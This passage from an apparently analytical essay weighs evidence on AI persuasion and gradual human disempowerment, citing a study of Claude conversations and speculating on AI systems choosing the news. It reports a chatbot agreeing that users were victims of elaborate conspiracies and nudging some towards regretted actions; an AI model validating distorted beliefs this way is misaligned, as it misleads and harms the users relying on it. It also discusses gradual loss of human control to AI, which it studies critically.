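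Evidence from outside experiments so far points to the same conclusion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's success in studies has not turned into persuasion in the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that real influence may be harder to achieve than laboratory results suggest. Slow influence would be hard to detect without a control group, so its apparent absence from public life is weaker evidence than the eight-week experiment.

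AI may also affect how firmly people hold their views. In the experiments in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but never more confident. Lower confidence can be a sign of open-mindedness, and it would matter for human control mainly if people became so unsure that they stopped trying to influence anything, which the experiments did not test.

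### What real conversations show

Some people ask a chatbot what to think. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgements with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

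Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, the chatbot agreed that the user was the victim of an elaborate conspiracy. Signs that users had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had taken an action they would not otherwise have wanted to take appeared in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because people who act on bad advice may never return to mention it.

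The rate varied widely by subject. Software development made up about 40% of use, and fewer than 1% of those conversations carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. At that rate, someone who asked about a relationship every day would have about 29 such conversations a year. Sharma and colleagues also estimated that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of distorted beliefs, so a rare problem could still affect many people.

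Moderate and severe risks also seemed to be becoming more common. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that the rate of these risks rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A shift towards personal subjects explains only part of this, because the rate also rose within those subjects. But users who rate conversations are not typical, and the kind of people who do so may have changed, so the study does not establish that Claude was having a worse effect on its users.

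Users rated these conversations positively more often than average. Even those who showed signs of adopting a false belief tended to be pleased, though those who acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it were not. Reporters found out about Horizon because subpostmasters knew they had been wronged and kept complaining. Someone who is grateful to a chatbot for uncovering a supposed conspiracy will not contact a newspaper about the harm it did, so slow harms that please their victims may be even less likely than other slow harms to become news.

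Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found that AI changes people's minds when they take part in an open argument, but has little effect when its influence is covert. Sharma and colleagues found that a small minority of users invite this kind of open influence by repeatedly asking the chatbot to tell them what to do or to judge people. AI's strongest effects on opinion are probably concentrated among these users, though neither study tested this.

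Neither study measures the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Sharma and colleagues say the gradual scenario is more structural and more permanent than what they counted. A citizen could have accurate beliefs and act on her own values even if no institution needed anything from her, and someone could take terrible advice from a chatbot in a country with perfectly responsive institutions. The results are a good reason to doubt claims that chatbots are quietly taking over the minds of most users, but they provide very little evidence about employers, armies or tax offices.

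It is too early to say whether journalists are neglecting a major harm or rightly ignoring a minor one. The argument that humans could gradually lose control to AI is plausible enough to justify some reporting now on how much organisations delegate and whether they can take decisions back, but it does not justify reporting the loss of control as an established fact.

### If AI systems choose the news

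All of this assumes that people will keep selecting the news. Kulveit and colleagues touch on the possibility that AI will supply it, which could either increase or reduce coverage of slow harms.

An AI system could make stories about structures, rather than people, much cheaper to report. It could read every council's contracts each month, compare them with those from ten years earlier, and alert an editor when officials had stopped rejecting recommendations from the software they use. A reporter would find this work tedious, and few newsrooms could pay someone to do it.

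The system's choices would depend on what its owner rewarded. If the owner wanted clicks, the system would probably learn the preferences that Upworthy's tests revealed and apply them more consistently than any editor. If its developers trained it on old newspapers, it might reproduce the news factors along with the prose. Sharma and colleagues found that users approve of conversations that may harm them, which is another reason not to rely on readers' immediate reactions.

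News from a chatbot raises a different problem, because the reader has to ask for it. Someone who has never heard that a river is losing its fish will not ask about it, but a newspaper's front page can show the story to people who were looking for the football results.

Replacing editors with an AI system would also be a step in the gradual loss of human control that editors were supposed to report. The system might cover that loss well. But if it didn't, fewer people would be left in newsrooms to notice the omission, and readers who depended on the system would have no easy way to find out.
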